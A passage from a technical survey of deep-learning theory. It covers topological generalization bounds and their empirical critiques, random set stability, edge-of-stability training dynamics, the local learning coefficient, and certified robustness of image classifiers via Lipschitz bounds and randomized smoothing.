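On the image tasks, the ratio of two settings that the developer chose before training predicts the gap better than either dimension does. The length of the weight vector also does better than either dimension in all five experiments, though its correlation with the gap changes sign between the housing and image tasks. Tan and colleagues also failed to reproduce an earlier positive result for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet. A few runs with high learning rates had very high dimensions but small gaps, which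 they could not explain.

They then fixed the batch size and controlled statistically for the learning rate. They tested four pairs of network and dataset at six batch sizes each, and in about two thirds of these cases the remaining correlation between Euclidean dimension and the gap was not significant. For FCN-5 on MNIST at batch size 256, the correlation was 0.08.

More of the correlations for the loss-based dimension remained significant, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be the better measure. However, seven of its eight significant correlations on the housing data were negative, meaning that once the learning rate was accounted for, a higher dimension usually went with a smaller gap. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

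Separate tests checked whether dimension and gap were independent given the learning rate. They found significant dependence in 20 of 24 cases on housing, but in only 4 of 24 on MNIST. A non-significant result does not prove independence, especially with only ten seeds per setting, but the MNIST results give no reason to think that lowering the dimension would reduce the gap.

Tan and colleagues also produced models that generalize badly by training networks on random labels before training them on the real ones. The theory predicts that both dimensions should be higher for these models than for normally trained ones. They were higher for AlexNet, but lower for FCN-5 on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Using higher dimension to detect bad models would therefore have failed for two of the three networks.

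The last test varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. As width increased, test accuracy rose, fell and then rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The Euclidean dimension also showed double descent, but the generalization gap changed in only one direction over the critical range of widths. The dimension was therefore related to test accuracy but did not track the generalization gap, which is the quantity the theorems bound. The test used only three random seeds per width.

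These tests covered the dimension but not the lifetime sums or magnitude. Andreeva and colleagues report positive scores across batch sizes, where the dimension often fails, and this answers part of the criticism. But one training setting still varies within each score, so the scores don't rule out a common cause. Later work by some of the same researchers cites the critique but does not repeat its tests on the newer measures.

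*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and reports strong correlations. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) describes newer measures that use small perturbations of the weights and so don't need the whole path. The learning rate doesn't affect these measures through the spacing of points along the path, but it can still affect them by changing where training ends.

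### The term that nobody can compute

Tan and colleagues conjecture that the information term may be so large that the part of the bounds involving dimension hardly matters. The size of the terms makes this plausible. In the case with 50,000 examples and a tree of length 10, the part of the bound without $I$ was 0.047. A tree a hundred times longer would raise it only to 0.056. Differences in tree length therefore cannot account for differences of several percentage points in the gap, even if the two correlate well.

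$I$ is the logarithm of the largest factor by which dependence between a sample and a path can raise their joint probability. It plays the same role as $\log M$ in the 2021 theorem. In the example, with $\zeta = 0.01$, the information term stays below 0.1 only if $I$ is at most about 107, or roughly 150 bits. A network that has memorized random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes carries about 166,000 bits of information about those labels. A network trained on real labels may depend much less on its sample, but nobody knows how much less. Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for evaluating $I$ for such high-dimensional paths, and $I$ can be infinite.

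### Random set stability

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace the information term with a form of algorithmic stability. Uniform stability compares the single models that two runs return. Random set stability compares two whole paths, $W$ and $W'$, from runs that share a random seed but have samples $S$ and $S'$ differing in $J$ examples. Choose any point $w$ on the first path, by a rule that may look at $S$. For example, the rule could pick the point with the largest gap. An algorithm is $\beta$-random set stable if some second rule, which knows only $w$ and $W'$, can always find a point $w'$ on the second path such that

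$$\mathbb{E}_U\left[|\ell(w;z)-\ell(w';z)|\right]\leq J\beta$$

for every example $z$, where the average is over the random seed $U$. The two points need not come from the same step, so a run that follows the same route more slowly still matches.

The proof uses part of the training sample as if it were a test set. Divide the $n$ examples into blocks of $J$, and replace one block with fresh examples before training. By stability, this changes the relevant losses by at most $J\beta$. The new path has never met the original block, so for those $J$ examples it is a fixed set of models and the counting argument applies. A small block is a poor test set, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{J}$, while removing a large block changes the path too much. The best compromise is $J$ of order $\beta^{-2/3}$, which makes both errors of order $\beta^{1/3}$. With the lifetime sum as the measure of complexity,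 the largest gap on the path is on average at most

$$\beta^{1/3}\left(2+2B+2B\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{2\log\left(1+4L\sqrt{n}\,E_1/B\right)}\right]\right).$$

The bound no longer has an information term, but it shrinks more slowly as data is added. If $\beta$ fell as $1/n$, the factor $\beta^{1/3}$ would be about 0.027 at 50,000 examples, compared with 0.0045 for a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the factor would take eight times as much data, compared with four times at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. With the tree of length 10, the full bound would be about 0.34.

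Proving that $\beta$ is this small is harder. For convex, smooth losses, Tuci and colleagues add up the possible drift between the runs at all $T$ steps, which gives a $\beta$ of order $T^2/n$. For 1,000 steps and 50,000 examples that is 20, above the largest possible loss of 1. A step size of 0.01 reduces it to 0.2, but $\beta^{1/3}$ is then 0.58 and the bound still exceeds 1.

Adding up the drift gives a looser bound than necessary here. In the convex proof by Hardt and colleagues, steps on a shared example never push the runs apart, so the limit on their final distance also holds at every earlier step. Using that limit once for the whole path gives $\beta\leq 2L^2\eta T/n$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or 0.0004 in this example. The bound is then about 0.92, which is below 1 but of no practical use. For non-convex losses, the proof again requires steps that shrink like $1/t$.

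### Measured stability

Tuci and colleagues do not prove a value of $\beta$ for Adam, the optimizer in their experiments, so they estimate it. They fine-tune a network for 500 steps, repeat the run with 50 training examples replaced, and look for the point on the first path that has the worst match on the second. They do this for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and for GraphSage on MNIST, with two learning rates, two batch sizes and five seeds.

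The estimates of $\beta$ range from 0.000064 to 0.00055. The largest gaps along the paths were 4.6 to 12.8 percentage points, while the computed bounds are 48% to 105%, about 8 to 15 times too large. Two of the eight bounds exceed 100%, so they guarantee nothing. The estimates of $\beta$ are also optimistic, as Tuci and colleagues acknowledge, because they use a few hundred test points, whereas the definition covers every possible example.

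However, the method can give tighter bounds than these. Tuci and colleagues' printed formula for the best block size divides by the cube root of $\log T$ when it should multiply, and the reported bounds match blocks of only 50 to 250 examples. Blocks of 250 would lower one transformer's 104% bound to 68%. With better block sizes, all eight bounds fall below 75% and are roughly 6 to 11 times the measured gap.

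None of these figures involves topology, because the calculation counts the 500 weight vectors as separate models. Tuci and colleagues test the lifetime sum separately, by varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples. When there were more examples, the lifetime sum rose more steeply with the gap, as expected if the sum is multiplied by a shrinking $\beta^{1/3}$. But the two also became less correlated, especially for GraphSage.

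The topological bounds of Tuci and colleagues hold only on average over samples and only for Euclidean distance. In the earlier ViT experiment, Euclidean lifetime sums were much worse predictors of the gap than loss-based ones, so the theory currently removes the information term only for the weaker predictor. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies random set stability to a different set, the random attractor of training, roughly the region of weights where a long run settles.

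## Stability of the training process and of the weights it finds

Whether a training run settles down depends on how its step size compares with the curvature of the loss. The simplest case is a loss with a single weight, $L(w)=\tfrac12 a w^2$, whose curvature is $a$ everywhere. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)\,w_t.$$

With learning rate $\eta=0.01$ and curvature $a=150$, each step multiplies the weight by $-0.5$, so it alternates between the two sides of the minimum as it converges. With $a=210$ the multiplier is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start. Gradient descent converges only if $a$ is below $2/\eta$, which is 200 here. A loss with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest is called the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges along any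 direction whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, even if it converges along the others.

### Training at the limit

Classical analyses of gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below this limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that in practice it usually does not. They used the whole training set at every step, which removes the randomness of ordinary training. In one run, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with $\eta=0.01$. The sharpness climbed to 200, the limit for this step size. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, more widely at each step, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later the training loss jumped, but the run did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

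The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks and in a small transformer trained on text. Cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run made the sharpness immediately start to rise again, and it stopped rising only at the new limit. Momentum raises the limit to $(2+2\mu)/\eta$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of past gradients kept, and the sharpness rose to that value too.

Staying below the limit is possible but very slow. For the image network VGG, the sharpness would rise from about 6 to about 2,228 if training used infinitely small steps. A step size that is stable throughout must therefore be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

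However, the sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. It also usually drops near the end of training with the cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification. When each step uses only a random batch of examples, the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower.

### Why training does not diverge

A valley that is steeper at one end than the other illustrates what prevents divergence. Let the loss be $L(x,y)=\tfrac12 yx^2$, so that $y$ is the curvature across the valley, with $\eta=0.01$ and a starting point of $x=0.01$ and $y=210$. The oscillation in $x$ initially grows by 10% per step. But the slope in the $y$ direction is $\tfrac12x^2$, which is positive on both sides of the valley, so every step also lowers $y$ by $0.005x^2$. This decrease is negligible at first, but after about 80 steps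 the oscillation reaches about 15 on either side, $y$ drops below 200, and the oscillation starts to shrink. When it has died away, $y$ is about 189.

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee showed that the same thing happens in general. Suppose the weights are displaced by $x$ from a central point $\bar w$ along the sharpest direction $u$, and let $S$ be the sharpness. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+xS(\bar w)\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

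The middle term changes sign as the weights oscillate, so it averages out. The last term does not average out, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. A quadratic approximation omits the last term, so it wrongly predicts divergence.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over the oscillation to get a smooth path that follows the gradient of the loss, minus the part that would raise the sharpness above $2/\eta$. They prove that the loss never rises along this path, so the jumps in the measured loss come from the oscillation around it. After a vision transformer reached the limit near step 2,900, its weights stayed close to the computed path, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted away. The derivation is informal and covers only training on the full data set. Its predictions get less accurate with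 very large steps, and loss spikes, which are more common with cross-entropy, can also make them inaccurate.

The push towards lower sharpness can affect some examples more than others. According to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), the effect on a group of examples depends on how the gradient of that group's loss aligns with the gradient of the sharpness. If lowering the sharpness raises a group's loss, the network learns that group more slowly.

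These results explain why the sharpness stops at the limit, but not why it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an explanation based on an exact identity. Let $d_k$ be the $k$-th step and $r_k$ an average of the curvature along it. Over $K$ steps,

$$\frac{\sum_k\lVert d_k\rVert^2r_k}{\sum_k\lVert d_k\rVert^2}=\frac2\eta-\frac{2\,(L(w_0)-L(w_K))}{\sum_k\lVert d_k\rVert^2}.$$

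The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so if the sum of the squared step lengths grows without bound, the average curvature must approach $2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$ and a total fall of 2, the average is 160 when the sum is 0.1 and 196 when it is 1. But the identity also holds for a quadratic with curvature 50, where the steps shrink so fast that the average stays at 50. The explanation therefore works only for runs whose steps don't shrink this fast, and oscillation at the limit of $2/\eta$ is itself one reason why they don't.

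Another line of work proves that training at the limit can converge. In one dimension, suppose the loss is $105x^2-50x^4$ near its minimum, so the curvature there is 210. With $\eta=0.01$, gradient descent starting close to the minimum settles into hopping between about $-0.22$ and $0.22$, because the loss gets less steep than a parabola further out. If the sign of the $x^4$ term is positive, the weight flies off. For a general loss $f$, the hopping is stable if

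$$3f'''(x)^2-f''(x)f''''(x)>0$$

at the minimum. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, uses this condition to prove convergence for losses that depend on the product of two weights, including a form of cross-entropy. A second paper by Gan, *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), extends the argument to networks whose minima form a continuous surface. The weights hop across the surface while drifting along it towards lower sharpness. The theorem requires a single sharpest direction and a starting point close to the surface. Gan notes that trained networks seem to satisfy the corresponding sign condition, but that nobody can derive this from first principles, and that the cause of the initial rise in sharpness is still unresolved.

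### Language models

Developers train language models on random batches with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested whether this training also runs at the limit of stability. At a saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and added just enough upward curvature to cancel any downward curvature. They then simulated training on this substitute at several multiples of the real step size. In one example, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size but diverged at 1.2 times, so the real run was close to the limit.

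Across more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters, training at the stability limit was common but not universal. It disappeared when the batches were small or after a large enough cut in the step size. Many training schedules end with such a cut, so a finished model may lie well inside the limit even if it was at the limit for most of training.

The tendency towards lower sharpness can't compensate for every step size. At the largest step size that Cai and colleagues describe, the estimated limit was about a tenth of the step size in use. Training continued, but such large steps led to a higher final loss. The limit also depends on the optimizer. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that different optimizers deviate from the theoretical threshold by systematically different amounts.

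Cai and colleagues also found downward curvature throughout pre-training. After the opening phase it was at most about a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature, but it still makes the quadratic approximation diverge at every step size. The downward curvature also means that these models were not at a minimum of the loss, which matters for any stability measure that assumes they were.

### When neurons can merge

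The step size also affects whether neurons in a network can merge. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) treat each hidden neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, so a layer is a cloud of points that moves during training.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the training rule must treat all neurons alike, so that swapping two neurons before a step has the same effect as swapping them afterwards. Gradient descent has this property because swapping two neurons of a layer, with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Second, if the weights change by some distance, the update must change by at most $K$ times that distance. For gradient descent, $K$ is the largest curvature of the loss.

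Now take two neurons a distance $r$ apart and swap them. Each moves by $r$, so the full list of weights moves by $\sqrt2\,r$. The neurons' updates also change places, so the full update moves by $\sqrt2$ times the difference between the two updates. By the second assumption, that difference is at most $Kr$. After a step of size $\eta$, the new distance $r'$ between the neurons therefore satisfies

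$$(1-\eta K)\,r\leq r'\leq(1+\eta K)\,r.$$

If $\eta$ is below the critical learning rate $1/K$, the lower bound is positive, so two different neurons can never land on the same point. For a continuous sheet of neurons, as in an idealized network of infinite width, a training step can then stretch and bend the sheet but cannot tear it or glue parts of it together. Above $1/K$, neurons may merge. The upper bound still holds, so merged neurons receive identical updates and never separate. They act as a single neuron, which reduces the network's capacity.

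The critical learning rate is half the largest stable step size. With $\eta=0.01$, neurons can merge once the sharpness reaches 100, and oscillation begins at 200. A run whose sharpness climbs to 200 is therefore already in the range where neurons can merge. Yang and colleagues suggest that training therefore has two phases, in which the network first learns its task with a fixed topology and then becomes simpler. This argument uses the sharpness at the current weights in place of the fixed constant $K$, which is reasonable for neurons that are already close together but is not part of the theorem.

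In the first experiments, each neuron had only two or three coordinates, so that its position could be plotted. The neurons started on a shape with two holes. Small steps bent the shape but kept the holes, while larger steps could destroy them. The small and large step sizes were sometimes close, such as 0.0008 and 0.0009 for one network with three coordinates per neuron.

A larger test trained 1,024 neurons on the MNIST digits, starting with the neurons on the surface of a sphere. Yang and colleagues counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids in the cloud of neurons and averaged the counts over ten runs. With gradient descent, the counts stayed the same at a step size of 0.02 and changed at 0.5. Test accuracy was good at both step sizes, so the network had learned even with the small steps. With Adam, a close relative of AdamW, the counts eventually changed even at the small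 step size. The team attributes this to rising sharpness, and their measurements fit that explanation. However, they prove only the swapping property for Adam, not the smoothness that the threshold requires.

The theorem is less informative about a real layer than about a continuous sheet, because a layer with 1,024 neurons is a finite set of points, and any two sets of 1,024 separate points have the same topology. The loops and voids in this experiment come from connecting points that lie within a quarter of the cloud's diameter of each other. Below the critical rate, neurons can become almost identical without merging. If $\eta K=0.5$, the lower bound allows the distance between them to halve at every step, which would reduce it to about a millionth of its initial value after 20 steps. The experiments show a change in behaviour between small and large step sizes, but only in small networks,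 and they do not test whether the lost capacity makes a model more or less accurate.

### How much room the weights have

When two neurons have merged, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the network's output and loss unchanged. Sharpness doesn't measure such flat directions, because it describes only the steepest one. At a sharpness of 200, moving the weights by 0.01 in the steepest direction away from a minimum raises the loss by about 0.01, whether the other directions are flat or nearly as steep.

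Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, takes all directions into account. It considers the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains, this volume shrinks roughly like a power of $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon)\sim\varepsilon^\lambda,$$

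and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means that a lot of room remains even when the permitted loss is tiny.

The loss $w^2$ stays within $\varepsilon=0.0001$ of its minimum for $w$ between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, an interval of width 0.02. For the loss $w^4$, the interval runs from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ and has width 0.2. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times narrower but the second only 10 times narrower. The widths are proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the coefficients are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$.

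If a loss with $d$ weights curves upwards in every direction, $\lambda=d/2$. The coefficient is therefore half the effective number of weights, and flat directions reduce it. The geometry is harder to analyse where flat directions cross. For example, if a neuron with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$ computes $a\tanh(bx)$, and the correct output is always 0, the loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$ when both weights are near zero. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best weights form a cross, and no smooth change of coordinates turns its centre into a simple bowl or trough. A more drastic transformation from algebraic geometry turns the loss into a product of powers, which gives $\lambda$ directly. In this example $\lambda=\tfrac12$, half the value it would have if the loss curved upwards in both weights. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the coefficient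 corresponds to the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry.

This means $\lambda$ does not change when a ReLU neuron's weights are rescaled without changing the network's output, whereas sharpness can change a great deal. However, $\lambda$ describes only how fast the volume shrinks, not how large it is. The losses $w^2$ and $10{,}000w^2$ both have $\lambda=\tfrac12$, but the intervals on which they stay within $\varepsilon=0.0001$ of zero are 0.02 and 0.0002 wide. An engineer who wants to know whether a network will still work after its weights are rounded to fewer digits needs the width.

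### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, and some networks with a single hidden layer. It derives upper bounds for other networks with one hidden layer.

For larger networks, researchers estimate $\lambda$ with a random walk. Starting from the trained weights, they repeatedly take a small gradient step and add random noise, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. After enough steps, the walk visits weights with a probability proportional to $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in loss and $T$ sets the amount of noise. If the volume grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the average rise in loss is $\lambda T$, so dividing the measured average by $T$ gives $\lambda$.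 With $T=0.0002$, for example, an average rise of 0.02 means $\lambda=100$.

Several errors can distort this estimate. For a quadratic loss, each direction should contribute $\tfrac12$, but with a step size $h$, a direction with curvature $a$ contributes $1/(2-ha)$. At $a=1/h$, half the stability limit, this is twice the correct value, and at $a=2/h$ the walk diverges, as gradient descent does. Smaller steps reduce this error but make the walk slow to explore flat directions. With $h=0.001$, a direction with curvature 0.1 contributes only 18% of its correct value after 1,000 steps. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* notes that such estimators may need many passes through the data before they settle.

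Researchers also add a force that pulls the walk back towards its starting point, to keep it from moving into another valley. This force suppresses the contribution of any direction in which the loss curvature is weaker than the force. The definition of $\lambda$ also assumes that no nearby weights have a lower loss, but the downward curvature that Cai and colleagues found in language models violates this assumption. If the walk finds losses lower than its starting loss, the estimate is too low and can be negative.

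These errors matter less when comparing two similar networks than when measuring a single one, provided they affect both networks equally. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, the original work on the estimator showed that its estimates reflect differences in complexity caused by common training techniques.

### Does a low coefficient mean a reliable model?

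The argument for a connection comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not pick one set of weights but gives every set a probability based on the data. With $n$ examples, a region of weights with training loss $L$ and coefficient $\lambda$ receives a total probability roughly proportional to

$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

When two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower learning coefficient $\lambda$ is favoured, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as a preference for simpler solutions. With 50,000 examples, lowering $\lambda$ by 10 has the same effect as lowering the loss by about 0.002. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) applies the same formula to sequence models and describes it as the basis of one approach to studying how neural networks develop during training.

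Ordinary training, however, uses gradient descent to find a single set of weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that Bayesian learning is the best understood method for models of this kind. The two methods can differ, for example, because gradient descent with a large step size avoids regions where the loss is too sharply curved. This sharpness limit depends on the step size and on how the weights are scaled, neither of which affects $\lambda$.

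Even a perfect Bayesian preference for simplicity would not guarantee reliability. Suppose every stop sign in a training set is on a grey pole and every other sign is on a wooden one. A network that identifies stop signs by the pole alone fits the data as well as one that uses the sign itself, and it may well be simpler. In that case it would have the lower coefficient but fail on stop signs with wooden poles.

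## Small changes to the input

Many image classifiers change their answers when an image changes too little for a person to notice. To measure such changes, researchers treat an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the old point and the new one, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

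A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the prediction provably stays the same. That prediction may still be wrong, since a network that confidently classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign can have a large certified radius around that input.

### From margin to radius

For the road-sign program, the safe distance was the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the score can stretch a distance between inputs. A network with several classes computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin $M$ is the gap between the two highest scores. If the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving the input by $r$ moves the list by at most $Lr$. The quickest way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise its rival by equal amounts, $Lr/\sqrt2$ each. The prediction therefore cannot change within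 the radius

$$R=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relationship to certify large networks with little computation and to train them for larger certified radii. Once $L$ is known, certifying an input takes a single run of the network.

A large margin doesn't by itself show that a network is stable under small changes to its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image reduces it to zero. Spread evenly over the image, that would change each pixel value by a third of one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The other network, which has Lipschitz constant 1, is certified stable for changes up to about 0.24, a radius that implies a margin of only 0.34.

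### Why multiplying layers gives loose bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The product of the layers' norms equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as possible. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. The two layers cancel, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. After ten such pairs the true constant is still 1, but the product exceeds a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

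Computing robustness exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Faster methods take one input and overestimate, at each layer, the set of values that changed versions of it could produce. According to Brau and colleagues, these methods are still too slow for real-time systems.

Estimating the norm of even a single layer needs care, because the usual power method approaches it from below. The method repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. If a layer stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.9, a vector halfway between them gives a first estimate of 0.951. The same error in each of 32 layers would make the certified radius about five times too large. Gram iteration, which repeatedly squares a matrix, approaches the norm from above. For this layer it gives 1.35,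 1.13, 1.05 and 1.01, all safe to use because none is below the true norm of 1.

Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share of the digits.

### Networks with a built-in limit

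The product is exact when every layer preserves all distances, as rotations and reflections do. Such matrices are called orthogonal. Designers can add a penalty during training that pushes the weight matrices close to orthogonal, but not always exactly so. To guarantee orthogonality, they can compute each matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, or start with orthogonal matrices and change them only by small rotations.

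Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, chose small rotations, which take little computation to approximate when training steps are short. Image networks usually also contain convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps round at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. They therefore shift some channels by one pixel instead of using convolutions. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

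A limit of 1 doesn't produce large margins by itself, so training must encourage them. The loss function typically penalizes any image on which the correct class leads by less than the margin needed for the target radius.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, classify many such noisy copies and return the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the top class under noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The majority answer then cannot change within

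$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and a single rival at 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is about 1.16.

To prove this for two classes, we look for the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give the top class to 99% of noisy copies. An adversary moves the image by a vector $\delta$, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst classifier gives the other class to the 1% of copies that lie farthest in the direction of $\delta$, where the move raises the density of copies most. Its boundary is therefore flat, at right angles to $\delta$, and 2.326 standard deviations (1.16) from the original image. After a move of 1.0, 63% of copies still get the top class. After a move of 1.16,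 the vote is tied. Because this classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

Smoothing also enforces a Lipschitz constant. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original network assigns a certain label to a noisy copy of $x$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$ for any original network.

The first drawback is the amount of computation. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image on a 2019 graphics card for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. At that error rate, even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified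 radius is only about $3.8\sigma$, and with 10,000 copies it is about $3.2\sigma$. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports MNIST results that show this limit. With $\sigma=0.25$, standard smoothing certifies 69.0% of digits correctly at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0.

The second drawback is lower accuracy, since more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, $\sigma=0.25$ gave 67% accuracy on unchanged images and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 gave 44% accuracy on unchanged images and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3. Later methods remove much of the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025),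 for example, does this for an off-the-shelf network that has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### Changing every colour value at once

Many robustness tests limit the change to each colour value instead of the total distance. If all $d$ values change by $a$, the image moves a distance of $a\sqrt d$. A limit of 8/255 per value, standard for CIFAR-10, therefore allows a distance of 1.74. For an ordinary ImageNet input with 150,528 values, even 4/255 allows 6.1. The radius of 1.16 protects such an image only against changes of up to about 0.8/255 per value.

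Noise other than Gaussian does not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a wide class of noise distributions, the certifiable change per value shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, a rate that Gaussian noise achieves. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that noise which works for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of order $a\sqrt d$ in almost every value. In the ImageNet example, this standard deviation is about 6, while colour values range from 0 to 1.

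Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise eventually hides the image as the number of pixels grows, but this is less certain when the extra pixels add little detail. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, because a classifier can average neighbouring pixels. If every pixel becomes a 4 × 4 block of equal pixels, $\sqrt d$ grows fourfold, but averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter. The limit also assumes that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the network's answers. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests avoiding the limit by collecting more information about the network.

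### Isoperimetry

Geometry may partly explain adversarial examples. An isoperimetric inequality compares the size of a set with the size of its boundary or neighbourhood. On a sphere, a round cap has the smallest neighbourhood of any set of its size. In high dimensions even that neighbourhood is very large, because nearly all of the sphere lies close to any equator.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 0.018 from zero. At least 99.7% of all points are therefore within 0.05 of any set that covers half the sphere, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. If a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere and its errors form a cap, the edge of the cap is 0.042 from the equator. Half of all points are then within 0.042 of an error, and 99% are within 0.084. With any other arrangement of the errors, at least as many points are within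 these distances.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proposed that adversarial examples result from this combination of a small error rate and high-dimensional geometry. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proved a similar result for every classifier on the sphere, if the classes are spread out enough. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), related theorems cover balls, cubes and data from certain generative models.

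Real images probably do not behave like this. They occupy a small, structured part of the space, and if the classes are far apart, a classifier can place its boundary in the gap and make no errors nearby. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concentration probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

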